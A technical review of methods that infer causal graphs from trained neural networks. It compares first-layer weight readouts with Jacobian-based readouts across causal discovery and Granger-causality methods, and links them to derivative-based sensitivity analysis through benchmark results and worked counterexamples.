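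Yi and colleagues benchmarked twelve causal-graph methods under eight violations of their usual assumptions, with more than 70,000 runs. They measured how much scaling matters by standardising every variable to a variance of 1, which was one of the eight violations. The table shows the average SHD for graphs with 10 variables and about 20 arrows, where an empty graph would score about 20.

| Method | Data | Original scale | Standardised |
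|---|---|---|---|
| Linear NOTEARS | Linear | 1.5 | 18.0 |
| Linear DAGMA | Linear | 1.2 | 17.9 |
| NOTEARS-MLP | Smooth nonlinear | 12.4 | 16.1 |
| Nonlinear DAGMA | Smooth nonlinear | 13.5 | 15.7 |
| GraN-DAG | Smooth nonlinear | 12.7 | 10.0 |
| CAM | Smooth nonlinear | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Yi and colleagues conclude that gradient-trained methods such as NOTEARS and GraN-DAG perform well under common violations of model assumptions, except changes of scale. The reported scores are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the best penalty strength for each dataset, which a user can't do without knowing the true graph.

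The cut-off is one possible cause of the decline, and unequal noise variances are another. NOTEARS and NOTEARS-MLP minimise squared error summed over all variables, which works best when every variable has the same noise variance. Ng and colleagues calculated that standardising data from dense 50-variable graphs can make the largest noise variance about 2,000 times the smallest. GraN-DAG learns a separate variance for each variable and selects arrows by a statistical test, so its stability fits either explanation.

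Changing the loss alone doesn't solve the problem. Ng and colleagues trained NOTEARS-MLP with a likelihood that allows unequal variances, and its SHD was still about 10 on graphs with 15 arrows, even with 100,000 samples.

### How DAGMA and SDCD choose their arrows

DAGMA replaces the matrix exponential in the acyclicity condition with a log-determinant, which is faster to compute. Its nonlinear version still uses first-layer norms as arrow strengths and penalises the absolute values of the first layer's weights.

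Waxman and colleagues ran this version on linear data, where the norms can be compared with the true coefficients. The graph had 10 variables and about 20 arrows. They chose the penalty that brought DAGMA's table closest to the true coefficients. DAGMA recovered the graph with only one false arrow, so its norms separated arrows from non-arrows well here. But they were a poor guide to how strong each arrow was, because they were too high for some arrows and too low for others, with no obvious pattern.

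Their own method, DAGMA-DCE, uses the root mean square of the derivative over the data:

Wₖⱼ = √( E (∂fⱼ/∂xₖ)² )

For a linear function, this score equals the absolute coefficient, and rescaling between layers doesn't change it. On the same data, its entries were much closer to the true coefficients. A user can therefore set the cut-off as a minimum effect, in units of output per unit of input. The score still depends on the units of the data and, like other averaged derivatives, can miss a yes/no input.

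SDCD, the method that *Stable Differentiable Causal Discovery* introduces, continues to use first-layer norms. It standardises the data and then proceeds in two stages:

1. It trains the networks with no condition on cycles and removes every input whose first-layer norm is below 0.2.
2. It retrains them on the remaining inputs with a growing penalty on cycles, and discards arrows with norms below 0.1. It then adds the others to the graph from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would complete a cycle.

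The paper proves that the first stage never removes a true parent, but the proof assumes unlimited data and a penalty on the number of arrows. The software instead penalises the arrows' norms and applies a cut-off of 0.2, so the guarantee doesn't extend to that cut-off.

SDCD addresses part of the rescaling problem because it also uses weight decay, which favours a balance between layers. In a network with one input and sigmoid units close to their linear range, the weights that produce a slope of s with the smallest penalty have a first-layer norm of 2√s, so a cut-off of 0.2 corresponds to a slope of 0.01. With several inputs the relation is less simple, but the norm still reflects the size of the effect.

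In simulations with standardised data and an average of four arrows per variable, the average SHDs were:

| Variables | Empty graph | SDCD | DCDI | DAGMA | Linear NOTEARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 14.7 | 24.3 | 25.3 | 35.3 |
| 20 | 80 | 35.7 | 31.7 | 62.0 | 75.4 |
| 40 | 160 | 64.0 | 102.4 | 115.3 | 147.9 |

DCDI, which doesn't have to infer the graph from weights, beat SDCD only at 20 variables. A method that uses first-layer norms can therefore be accurate. It is unclear how much the norms contribute, because SDCD also uses a more stable acyclicity condition, and removing either that condition or the first stage made SDCD's results worse.

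The default cut-off for NOTEARS performed poorly in these experiments or left cycles in the graph. The experimenters instead searched for the cut-off that kept the largest acyclic graph. This removes cycles but doesn't test whether the remaining arrows are real.

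## Time-series forecasters: from first-layer penalties to Jacobian penalties

GraN-DAG and NOTEARS-MLP need a condition against cycles because their data have no time order. In a time series, causes come before their effects, so a network that predicts the next values from past ones can only produce arrows that point forwards in time. Two series can affect each other without creating a cycle, so researchers can drop the condition. They still have to find out which past values the network uses, and over a few years they moved from reading first-layer weights to computing derivatives.

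### Granger causality

Clive Granger proposed in 1969 that one series causes another if adding its past to the rest of the recorded past improves predictions of the other. For example, rainfall Granger-causes a river's level if forecasts based on all other recorded data, including the river's own past level, become more accurate when past rainfall is added. Because the definition concerns prediction, a series can Granger-cause another that it doesn't affect if the two share an unrecorded cause.

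The classical version uses a linear model called a vector autoregression (VAR):

xₜ = A⁽¹⁾xₜ₋₁ + … + A⁽ᴷ⁾xₜ₋ₖ + noise

Here xₜ holds the values of all series at time t, and K is the largest lag. Series j does not Granger-cause series i exactly when the entry Aᵢⱼ is zero at every lag.

*Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series* (Tank, Shojaie and colleagues, 2018) extends this to nonlinear forecasters. It defines series j as non-causal for series i if changing j's past, with all other pasts fixed, never changes the output of the function that predicts i. This definition turns a question about forecasting accuracy into one about which inputs a function depends on.

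### One network per series: cMLP and cLSTM

Tank and colleagues train a separate network for each target series. In the feedforward version, cMLP, the inputs are the last K values of every series, and training minimises

squared prediction error + λ · Σⱼ ‖first-layer weights from series j, all lags together‖

The penalty uses the unsquared norm, so it can push a whole group of weights to zero. After each gradient step, the optimiser shortens each series' weight vector by a fixed amount, or sets it to exactly zero if it is shorter than that. Each series with nonzero weights gets an arrow, so the method needs no cut-off. A second version penalises distant lags more heavily, so it also selects how far back each influence reaches.

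The recurrent version, cLSTM, uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the series one time step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. New values enter through four weight matrices, and the penalty covers the weights from series j in all four.

Tank, Covert and colleagues (2017) had already pointed out in *An Interpretable and Sparse Neural Network Model for Nonlinear Granger Causality Discovery* that zero weights are sufficient for non-causality but not necessary, because nonzero weights could cancel exactly. They rely on the penalty to drive an input's weights to zero when the output doesn't depend on that input. The shrinking argument for NOTEARS-MLP supports their approach.

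A standard test is Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere with its variables arranged in a ring:

dxᵢ/dt = (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₂) xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ + F

Each variable depends on itself and three neighbours, and a larger forcing constant F makes the system more chaotic. With F = 10 and 500 time points, Tank and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.957 for cMLP and 0.761 for cLSTM. With F = 40 and 1,000 points, they report 0.920 for cMLP and 0.963 for cLSTM.

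### Why a shared network can't be read from its first layer

Forecasters usually train one network to predict all series at once, which takes far fewer parameters than cMLP. For 100 series, one cMLP model has about 11 million parameters, while a comparable shared network has about 110,000.

But a first-layer norm gives only one number per input, whatever the target. Suppose a network predicts electricity demand from a hidden unit that receives only temperature, and supply from another that receives only price. The norm for temperature is the same for both targets, although only the demand prediction uses it. *Granger Causality using Neural Networks* (2022) gives the same reason for using a separate network for each target.

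The connectivity matrix and the Jacobian both have a separate row for each target, but only the Jacobian accounts for cancellation.

### JGC: penalise weights, read derivatives

Suryadi, Ong and Chew (2022) took a first step in *Jacobian Granger Causal Neural Networks for Analysis of Stationary and Nonstationary Data*, the preprint of a 2023 journal article. Their method, JGC, still trains one network per target. Each input first passes through a gate, a single unit with its own weight, and training penalises the sum of the absolute gate weights. Each input's score is the derivative of the trained network's output with respect to that input, summarised over time.

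These scores are rarely zero, so JGC needs a rule for selecting inputs. It trains three networks and discards every input that scores below 1% of the highest score in the same run. It then goes down each ranking and stops at the first input that isn't in all three. The reasoning is that real causes should rank high in every run, while the ranks of irrelevant inputs should vary.

cMLP beat JGC on Lorenz-96 with F = 40, with an AUPRC of 0.991 to JGC's 0.929. On simulated brain scans (fMRI), JGC led by 0.438 to 0.187, but Suryadi and colleagues attribute this to JGC's extra inputs, the other series' values at the same moment as the target. TCDF, the only other method that used these inputs, scored 0.431, so the derivative may have contributed little to JGC's lead.

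### JRNGC: penalise the Jacobian itself

Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality*, brought the derivative into training. Their method, JRNGC, trains one shared network and minimises

squared prediction error + λ · (size of the Jacobian)

One version measures size by the sum of the absolute entries, the other by the sum of their squares. The first needs the full Jacobian at every training step. With 100 series, a pass through the training data took 9.8 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for the second version, which estimates the sum of squares by random projection:

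1. Draw a random vector v of length 1, with one component for each of the D targets.
2. Combine the predictions into a single number, v · x̂.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to all inputs, and add up the squared derivatives.

The average result is the sum of squares divided by D. For example, a Jacobian with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) has a sum of squares of 25. With v = (cos θ, sin θ), the procedure gives 9cos²θ + 16sin²θ, which averages 25/2 = 12.5. The published formula omits the factor D, which only changes the scale of λ.

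After training, JRNGC computes the derivative of each target with respect to each past value. These derivatives show which lags matter even in a recurrent network, where the weights are the same at every time step.

Shrinking one layer and enlarging the next can lower a first-layer penalty but not a Jacobian penalty. However, with a yes/no series like x₄ in the hand-worked network, training could lower the Jacobian penalty by making the switch steeper, which would hide the network's use of that input.

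### Results against cMLP

The table shows the AUPRC that Zhou and colleagues report for finding which series drive which, ignoring the lag.

| Data | cMLP | JGC | JRNGC, absolute penalty | JRNGC, squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR, 10 series | 0.923 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| VAR, 100 series | 0.851 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| Lorenz-96, F = 10 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Lorenz-96, F = 40 | 0.968 | 0.943 | 0.994 | 0.989 |
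| Simulated fMRI | 0.726 | 0.536 | 0.707 | 0.749 |

JRNGC leads clearly on the VAR data and narrowly on Lorenz-96. On fMRI, the squared version scores 0.023 higher than cMLP in both AUPRC and AUROC, while the absolute version scores lower than cMLP on both.

The fMRI result is also weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from one simulated subject with 15 brain regions and 200 time points. The stated share of true links, 14.67%, corresponds to 33 of 225 possible links, which include each region's link to itself. If all 15 self-links are among the 33, a method that ranked them first and ordered the rest at random would have an AUPRC of about 0.6. Suryadi and colleagues excluded self-links and used five subjects, which helps explain why cMLP scored only 0.187 in their test.

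CausalTime is a benchmark of time series generated by models fitted to real air-quality, traffic and medical recordings. On these, JRNGC's AUROCs were 0.928, 0.729 and 0.754 respectively, against 0.717, 0.603 and 0.574 for Tank and colleagues' method. But three other methods scored higher than JRNGC on the medical data, although one of them, eSRU, which reads first-layer weights, was ahead by only 0.002. On air quality, JRNGC had the best AUROC, but its AUPRC of 0.783 was well below the 0.926 of LCCM, a method based on reconstructing the system's dynamics.

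### How much comes from the penalty

In the most informative experiments, Zhou and colleagues kept the derivative readout and removed the penalty. They tested networks with zero, one or five residual layers, which are hidden layers that add their output to their input. The entries are AUPRCs.

| Residual layers | Penalty | VAR, 100 series | fMRI | Lorenz-96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 0.667 | 0.266 | 0.571 |
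| 0 | yes | 0.950 | 0.749 | 0.692 |
| 1 | no | 0.501 | 0.175 | 0.772 |
| 1 | yes | 0.894 | 0.448 | 0.959 |
| 5 | no | 0.606 | 0.227 | 0.959 |
| 5 | yes | 0.688 | 0.329 | 0.989 |

Without the penalty, the best network's score on fMRI falls from 0.749 to 0.266, far below cMLP's 0.726. The penalty raises the AUPRC in every row, but with five layers it slightly lowers the AUROC on fMRI, from 0.766 to 0.748.

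A second experiment used an ordinary LSTM on Lorenz-96 with F = 40:

| Network | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without a penalty, read by derivatives | 0.661 | 0.539 |
| cLSTM, first-layer penalty, read by weights | 0.896 | 0.854 |
| LSTM with the Jacobian penalty, read by derivatives | 0.942 | 0.929 |

Adding the Jacobian penalty raised the LSTM's AUROC by 0.281 and put it 0.046 ahead of cLSTM. Without the penalty, the LSTM did much worse than cLSTM, even though cLSTM's scores come from the first layer alone, so replacing weights with derivatives did not improve the result by itself.

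Overfitting probably explains the poor scores without the penalty. On Lorenz-96, the unpenalised JRNGC network had a training loss of 0.0047 and a test loss of 0.109, about 23 times as large. With the penalty, the training loss was 0.020 and the test loss was 0.083, about four times as large. The unpenalised network's derivatives describe it correctly, but the network has fitted noise, as with GraN-DAG's superfluous inputs.

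In the Lorenz-96 column, depth matters more than the penalty. Going from zero to five layers without the penalty raises the AUPRC from 0.571 to 0.959, a larger gain than the penalty produces at any depth. The score of 0.959 is close to the 0.968 that cMLP reached on the corresponding lag-by-lag task. A shallow network can't represent the dynamics well, so its derivatives are inaccurate however much training penalises them.

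Depth has the opposite effect on fMRI, where the best network has no residual layers. As published, the model's formula then contains two linear layers with no activation function between them. If the code follows the formula, this network is linear, so its Jacobian is the same at every data point and equals the signed path sum. The squared penalty then amounts to ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients of a linear model. The nearly identical scores from repeated runs fit this reading. The drop from 0.749 to 0.266 would then show the benefit of regularising a linear regression on 200 time points, and would not be evidence about interpreting nonlinear networks. Part of the drop may also come from self-links, since 0.266 is too low for a ranking that puts self-links first.

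A cleaner test would apply both readouts to the same trained network, for example by comparing a cLSTM's derivatives with its first-layer norms. None of these experiments does this. JGC comes closest, because it penalises weights and reads derivatives, but it also differs from cMLP in architecture and inputs. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, JGC had a higher AUPRC than cMLP on VAR data and a lower one on Lorenz-96 and fMRI. On this evidence, most of JRNGC's advantage comes from the penalty's effect on the network during training. The readout contributes mainly by making a shared network usable.

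Zhou and colleagues also tried replacing the size penalty with a penalty on cycles in the Jacobian. On DREAM4, a benchmark of simulated gene networks that contain feedback loops, the AUPRC fell from 0.253 to 0.042.

### GCD and the order of averaging

The mean absolute Jacobian takes absolute values before averaging so that slopes of opposite sign don't cancel. This matters for forecasters, whose derivatives can change sign from one time step to the next.

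Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes*, introduce a method, GCD, whose published formula seems to average first. GCD trains one shared network with a single hidden layer. For each target i, it adds up the predictions over all time steps, differentiates the sum with respect to series j at each lag, takes absolute values and averages over the k lags:

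Gᵢⱼ = (1/k) Σ_τ | Σₜ ∂x̂ₜ,ᵢ / ∂xₜ₋τ,ⱼ |

The sum over time is inside the bars, so slopes of opposite sign cancel. Training penalises the sum of these scores, so under this formula a network could lower the penalty by balancing positive and negative slopes while still using the input.

The accompanying text suggests otherwise. Liu and colleagues explain that the absolute value makes positive and negative contributions both count, because the sign may vary over time. A common programming technique would reconcile the two. If the software stores each time window as a separate copy of the input, each prediction depends only on its own window, so differentiating the sum of the predictions gives each window's slopes separately. Taking their absolute values before averaging then gives the mean absolute Jacobian.

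GCD's code probably takes absolute values before averaging, judging by its results on Lorenz-96. In that system, the slope of variable i's rate of change with respect to xᵢ₋₁ is xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₂. All the variables have the same long-run average, so this slope averages zero, and a signed average would nearly miss one of each variable's four true inputs. If that input ranked no better than the false ones, the AUROC would be about 0.875, even with the other three ranked perfectly. GCD's reported AUROC is 1.000 for F = 10 and F = 20. This isn't proof, because a signed average over a finite series wouldn't be exactly zero and could still rank that input above the false ones.

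Other descriptions of Jacobian readouts are just as imprecise. Suryadi and colleagues call their summary the "absolute mean value", which could mean the mean of the absolute values or the absolute value of the mean. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues count a link as causal only if its Jacobian entry is above zero, which would discard every input that lowers its target. In Lorenz-96, xᵢ₋₂ has a negative effect on average, so JRNGC's perfect scores there imply that the ranking used absolute or squared values. Anyone reusing these methods should check in the code whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging.

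### GCD's results and significance test

Liu and colleagues tested GCD on Lorenz-96 with 40 variables and 1,000 time points. With F = 40, it had an AUROC of 0.997 and an AUPRC of 0.975, compared with 0.972 and 0.943 for cMLP.

DREAM4 is much harder, with 100 genes and 210 time points in each of five networks. GCD's AUROCs ranged from 0.625 to 0.782, and cMLP's from 0.509 to 0.652. GCD's AUPRCs ranged from 0.072 to 0.138, several times the roughly 0.02 expected from guessing, but most of its high-ranked links must still be false. The comparison omits JRNGC, the method most similar to GCD. Zhou and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.766 and an AUPRC of 0.253 for JRNGC on DREAM4, but they don't give separate results for the five networks.

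GCD decides which links to keep by a significance test:

1. Decompose each series into waves of different frequencies, shift every wave by a random amount and add them up again. The new series has the same rhythm as the old one but no relation to the others.
2. Train GCD on the artificial series and record its scores.
3. Repeat this N times.
4. For each link, compute the share of artificial scores that are at least as high as the real one. This is the p-value.
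5. Correct the p-values for the number of links tested, and keep links below 0.05.

The idea resembles Olden and Jackson's randomisation test, but GCD's test preserves each series' own pattern over time. JRNGC's test cuts the series into pieces taken from different times, which can leave periodic series partly aligned. Compared with no test, GCD's test raised the AUROC by 3.7% on Lorenz-96 and 3.9% on DREAM4, while time-shifting raised it by 1.6% and 2.3%.

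When N is small, the p-value formula can let through many false links. A false link's score exceeds all N artificial scores by chance with probability 1/(N + 1), and its p-value is then exactly zero, which passes any correction. A DREAM4 network has 9,900 possible links between genes, about 98% of them false, so with N = 100 around 96 false links would pass. The usual remedy is to count the real score among the artificial ones, which makes a p-value of zero impossible. But with about 200 true links to find, the test would need roughly a thousand artificial datasets, each with its own training run.

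The ablation removes only this test, so it doesn't show how GCD would perform without its gradient penalty. JRNGC's experiments remain the best evidence on that.

### GeoDCD: the same readout at a larger scale

Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-aware neural causal discovery for large-scale spatiotemporal systems*, apply a derivative readout to data from thousands of locations. Their method, GeoDCD, uses map coordinates to group the variables into regions and trains a transformer to predict the next step. It penalises a table of connections inside the network, not the Jacobian. After training, it computes the size of each derivative in every time window before averaging, so opposite signs can't cancel over time.

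On Lorenz-96 with 128 variables, GeoDCD had an F1 score of 0.99 (F1 combines the share of true links found with the share of proposed links that are true). It made 9.6 errors on average, compared with 15.2 for the best competitor. When Yan and colleagues replaced the coordinate-based grouping with a fixed grouping that ignored location, F1 fell to 0.77 and errors rose to 202. The readout was the same in both cases, so here too the accuracy depended mainly on the trained model.

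In air pressure data from 10,512 points around the globe, GeoDCD identified the southern Indian Ocean as the strongest source of influence. This fits known wind patterns, but there is no true graph to compare it with.

Yan and colleagues set out several limits. A link is a sensitivity of the fitted forecaster and doesn't predict what an intervention would do. Hidden common causes, missing variables and coarse time steps can distort the graph. Grouping by location helps only if location matters to the system. Differences in measurement scale, noise and sampling rate can bias link strengths. The full Jacobian also takes a lot of computing resources, since with 10,512 points it has about 110 million entries for each time window.

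### Inputs that change only the spread

All the forecasters above minimise squared error. Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani (2026), in *Mask2Cause*, object that such forecasters ignore causes that affect only the target's spread, as the best predictor did in one of Ewald and colleagues' examples. A time-series version is

yₜ = √(1 + x²ₜ₋₁) · ηₜ

where η is random noise with mean zero. A large past value of x makes y more volatile, but the best forecast of y is zero whatever x was, so even a perfect reading of the network would report no link.

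Mask2Cause predicts a mean and a variance and maximises the Gaussian likelihood. Muhammad and colleagues compared it with a squared-error version of the same model on simulated data in which each link affects either the mean or the variance:

| Links that affect only the variance | AUROC, squared error | AUROC, likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 27 | 0.764 | 0.998 |
| 20 of 27 | 0.633 | 0.997 |
| 27 of 27 | 0.521 | 1.000 |

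The squared-error scores are close to 0.741, 0.630 and 0.500, the expected scores for a model that ranks the mean links perfectly and the others at random.

This objection concerns what the forecasters predict, and derivatives could still serve as the readout. If a network also predicts the variance, the derivative of that variance with respect to x is nonzero almost everywhere in the example. GraN-DAG's likelihood Jacobian has the same advantage when its networks predict variances. However, modelling the variance doesn't always help. On CausalTime's medical data, the squared-error version of Mask2Cause scored 0.90 and the likelihood version 0.86.

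Muhammad and colleagues also criticise methods that extract the graph after training, because the user has to choose how to take absolute values, average over time and set a threshold. Mask2Cause instead learns a table of numbers between 0 and 1 that controls how much information each series passes to each of the others, much as DCDI does. But with several layers, information can travel from one series to another through a third, so a low entry for two series doesn't by itself rule out that one influences the prediction of the other.

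### Removing an input and comparing errors

Sultan and Ombao (2025), in *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, return to Granger's original question of whether one series improves the forecast of another. They train one shared network with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, but no penalty for selecting inputs. To test whether series i causes series j, they predict j on test data twice, once with the past of i intact and once with all of it set to zero. They repeat this with many random dropout patterns and count how often the error is larger without i.

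This could avoid the problem found in the JRNGC ablation. If the network uses a series only to fit noise, the series still affects the predictions and so has a nonzero derivative, but removing it doesn't make predictions on new data worse. Removal also works for yes/no inputs, whose derivatives can be close to zero.

The evidence so far is limited. In simulations with three series and 1,000 time points, the method had an AUROC of 1.00 when one series drove two others or two drove one, and 0.88 when the series formed a chain. The chain result had a standard deviation of 0.18 over three datasets. One series influenced another through tanh(|x|), which has a positive slope for positive x and a negative slope for negative x. If the driving series is symmetric around zero, these slopes cancel, so a signed average of derivatives would miss the influence, while removal and the mean absolute Jacobian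 would detect it. Sultan and Ombao also report success on larger VAR and Lorenz-96 systems, but they averaged over only four and two runs, respectively.

Unlike Granger's procedure, theirs doesn't retrain the network without the series. Suppose two series are identical and the network predicts the target from their average. Setting either one to zero makes the forecast worse, so both appear to be causes. A network retrained without one of them would rely on the other and predict just as well, so by Granger's definition neither adds anything to the other. If a series never comes near zero, part of the extra error could also come from giving the network a value it has never seen. Sultan and Ombao tried training with randomly chosen series set to zero, which prepares the network for such gaps, but found it could recover the links without this step.

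## Test functions on which derivatives mislead

The forecasting benchmarks mix two kinds of error, because a network can learn the wrong function and a derivative can summarize the right one poorly. Writing the function down as a formula removes the first kind. Engineers do this to test methods of sensitivity analysis, the study of how much each input of a computer model contributes to the variation in its output. Simulators of floods or oil reservoirs can be slow to run, so engineers have looked for measures of importance that take little computation. One of them is closely related to the mean absolute Jacobian.

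### Elementary effects, squared derivatives and shares of variance

Morris's method measures slopes over large steps. It divides each input's range into a few levels, and the elementary effect of input i at point x is

EEᵢ(x) = ( f(x with xᵢ raised by Δ) − f(x) ) / Δ

The method starts from a random grid point, changes each input once, one after another, and then repeats this from new starting points. With d inputs, each such path takes d + 1 runs of the model. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) applies the method to a seven-input simulator of human physiology. It uses four levels, steps of two-thirds of each input's range, and 20 paths of eight runs for each case.

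Morris averaged the effects with their signs, so positive and negative effects could cancel. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli therefore proposed averaging their absolute values, which gives a score called μ*. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) recommends looking at both averages, because a large μ* with a small signed average indicates cancellation.

The link to derivatives comes from Sobol’ and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*. They prove that for smooth functions μ* approaches the mean absolute derivative as the steps shrink and the number of points grows. They also study the mean squared derivative,

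νᵢ = E[ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² ]

which researchers call a derivative-based global sensitivity measure, or DGSM.

To judge these scores, one needs a measure of each input's actual effect. The usual choice is the Sobol' total index. Take a random point x, redraw input i independently while keeping the other inputs fixed, and call the new point x′. The index is

Sᵢ = E[ (f(x) − f(x′))² ] / (2 Var f)

The total Sobol index of input i is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if one knew every input except i. It measures the effect of finite changes in input i, averaged over pairs of values and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If inputs interact, the indices can add up to more than 1, because each index includes all the interactions involving its input.

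### Why small derivatives are informative and large ones are not

For independent inputs spread evenly over [0, 1], Sobol' and Kucherenko prove that

Sᵢ ≤ νᵢ / (π² Var f)

When every input except i is held fixed, the output is a curve over [0, 1]. Subtracting the curve's mean gives a curve u, and by a classical inequality the average of u² is at most 1/π² times the average squared slope of u. Half a cosine wave, cos(πx), reaches this limit, since its variance is 1/2 and its average squared slope is π²/2. Averaging the inequality over the other inputs and dividing by Var f gives the bound.

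A curve can't move far without a slope, but it can have steep slopes and stay within a narrow range if it repeatedly rises and falls. A small νᵢ therefore proves that the input has little effect, but a large νᵢ doesn't prove that the effect is large. Even for a straight line, the bound is slightly loose, at 12/π², or about 1.22, when the true index is 1.

A similar argument applies to the mean absolute derivative. As xᵢ crosses its range with the other inputs fixed, the difference between the highest and lowest output is at most the average absolute slope. If f is smooth and the average covers the whole range, a mean absolute derivative of zero proves that the input has no effect. An input that has an effect can still score zero if the data leave gaps, too few points fall where f slopes, or f jumps.

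### A ripple with steep slopes and almost no effect

Consider

f = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂)

with both inputs spread evenly and independently over [0, 1]. The output follows x₁ almost exactly, with a ripple of about 159 cycles on top. The ripple never moves the output by more than 0.02, but its slope is 10 cos(1000x₂), and the average size of that is 20/π, or about 6.4.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
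| Mean absolute derivative | 1 | 6.4 |
| Mean squared derivative | 1 | 50 |
| Upper bound on the total index | 1.2 | 61 |
| Total index | 0.9994 | 0.0006 |
| Largest finite-change effect | 1 | 0.02 |
| Morris's μ*, four levels, steps of 2/3 | 1 | 0.008 |

The mean absolute derivative is more than six times as large for x₂ as for x₁, although x₂ supplies only about 0.06% of the variance. The bound on the index for x₂ is correct but uninformative, because the index can't exceed 1. Doubling the ripple's frequency would double its mean absolute derivative without changing its variance.

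*On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) cites overly loose bounds as one reason for weighting the squared derivatives differently across an input's range. One such weighting counts slopes near the middle of the range more than those near the ends. It gives the exact index for any input with a linear effect, but it lowers the bound for the ripple only from 61 to 50.

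Morris's coarse steps give the right ranking here because they jump over the ripple, but they would also jump over a large one. If x₂ entered the function through cos(6πx₂), it would swing the output between −1 and 1, yet every step of 2/3 would cover exactly two cycles and give an effect of zero. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014) say in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* that one of the method's main drawbacks is that it can't correctly account for effects on scales much smaller than the step.

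### Milder cases from the literature

The ripple is an extreme example, but derivatives can also misrank the inputs of less contrived functions. Sobol' and Kucherenko give this counterexample:

f = Σ (xᵢ − ½) + 50 (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)⁵, with the sum running over four inputs

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total index | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| Mean squared derivative | 1.22 | 3.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
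| Mean absolute derivative | 1.02 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Upper bound on the total index | 0.354 | 0.938 | 0.288 | 0.288 |

Although x₁ and x₂ are equally important, x₂ has a larger mean squared derivative than the other three inputs combined. The fifth power makes the function very steep in x₂ near the ends of its range, and squaring exaggerates those slopes. The mean absolute derivative is also largest for x₂, but by a much smaller margin.

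In *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012) extended the bound to many other input distributions and tested it on a function with 20 inputs, of which ten matter. The largest bound was 7.98, for an input whose total index was only 0.165. The next largest, 1.53, was for an input with an index of 0.055, the second lowest of the ten. The bounds would therefore have misranked the important inputs, but they were close to zero for the inputs that didn't matter, so they would have worked well for discarding them.

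On smoother functions the bound can be tight. Sobol' and Kucherenko tested a function of 15 normally distributed inputs that combines linear, quadratic, sine and cosine terms, and no bound exceeded the true index by more than 26%. So how misleading a large derivative is depends on how much the function bends within the range of the data, which is usually unknown in advance for a trained network.

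### A step that the sample misses

A steep step can hide an important input. Let f be 0 below x = 0.5, rise linearly to 1 over a short width w, and stay at 1 after that. The slope is 1/w on the rise and zero elsewhere, so for any w the mean absolute derivative is w · (1/w) = 1, the total change in the output.

An average over a finite sample behaves differently:

| Width of the rise | Slope on the rise | True mean absolute derivative | Chance that 100 random points all miss the rise |
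|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 90% |
| 0 (a jump) | none | 0 | 100% |

When the rise is 0.001 wide, a sample of 100 points usually gives a score of 0. If one point lands on the rise, the score is 1,000/100 = 10. No sample of this size can give a score close to the true value of 1. It takes about 3,000 points to have a 95% chance of hitting the rise at all, and about 100,000 to reduce the typical error to 10%.

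More data eventually help here, unlike with the yes/no switch in the hand-worked network, where no data point can fall on the slope. In both cases, the step is easy to detect with a finite change in the input. Redrawing x at random puts the old and new values on opposite sides of the step about half the time, so a handful of pairs is enough.

If the width shrinks to zero, the derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so more data can't help. This doesn't contradict the bound, which assumes a differentiable function. Ordinary networks with sigmoid or ReLU units have no true jumps, but decision trees and models that round their inputs do.

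### Two functions that agree on all the data

Correlated inputs cause a problem even for very simple functions. Suppose x₂ equals x₁ at every data point, and compare

f = x₁ and g = 100x₁ − 99x₂

The two functions give identical predictions on all the data, so the data can't determine which one a network should learn. Their Jacobians are (1, 0) and (100, −99), so the mean absolute Jacobian gives x₂ a score of 0 for f and 99 for g. Both scores are correct, because g responds strongly to x₂ when x₂ changes alone.

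The inputs don't have to be exactly equal. If x₂ differs from x₁ by random errors with a standard deviation of 0.001, the predictions of f and g typically differ by 0.1. If the target is x₁ plus noise with a variance of 1, the mean squared error is 1 for f and about 1.01 for g, a gap that is hard to detect in a small dataset. The predictions differ much more away from the data. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, f gives 1 and g gives 100.

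This bears on a claim in *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020), which presents an R package for computing derivatives of neural networks. Pizarroso and colleagues argue that derivatives are a robust diagnostic because their result "depends solely on how well the neural network predicts the output". If the predictions are precise enough, they write, the derivatives will be the same whatever the network's structure and training conditions.

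The functions f and g predict equally well but have very different derivatives because the inputs are correlated. Derivatives can also differ without correlation: the function x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂) never differs from x₁ by more than 0.01, but their derivatives with respect to x₂ differ by up to 10. Good predictions therefore determine the derivatives only if the inputs vary separately and the network is smooth between data points.

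Those conditions hold in the example that Pizarroso and colleagues use to introduce the package. The data have three independent inputs, and the target is x₁² − 0.5x₂ plus a little noise. The network's root mean square derivative with respect to the irrelevant x₃ was 0.03, compared with about 2 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. Real data are often less favourable. In the survey of bus passengers in Granada, derivative scores varied widely among 50 networks with the same architecture and training data.

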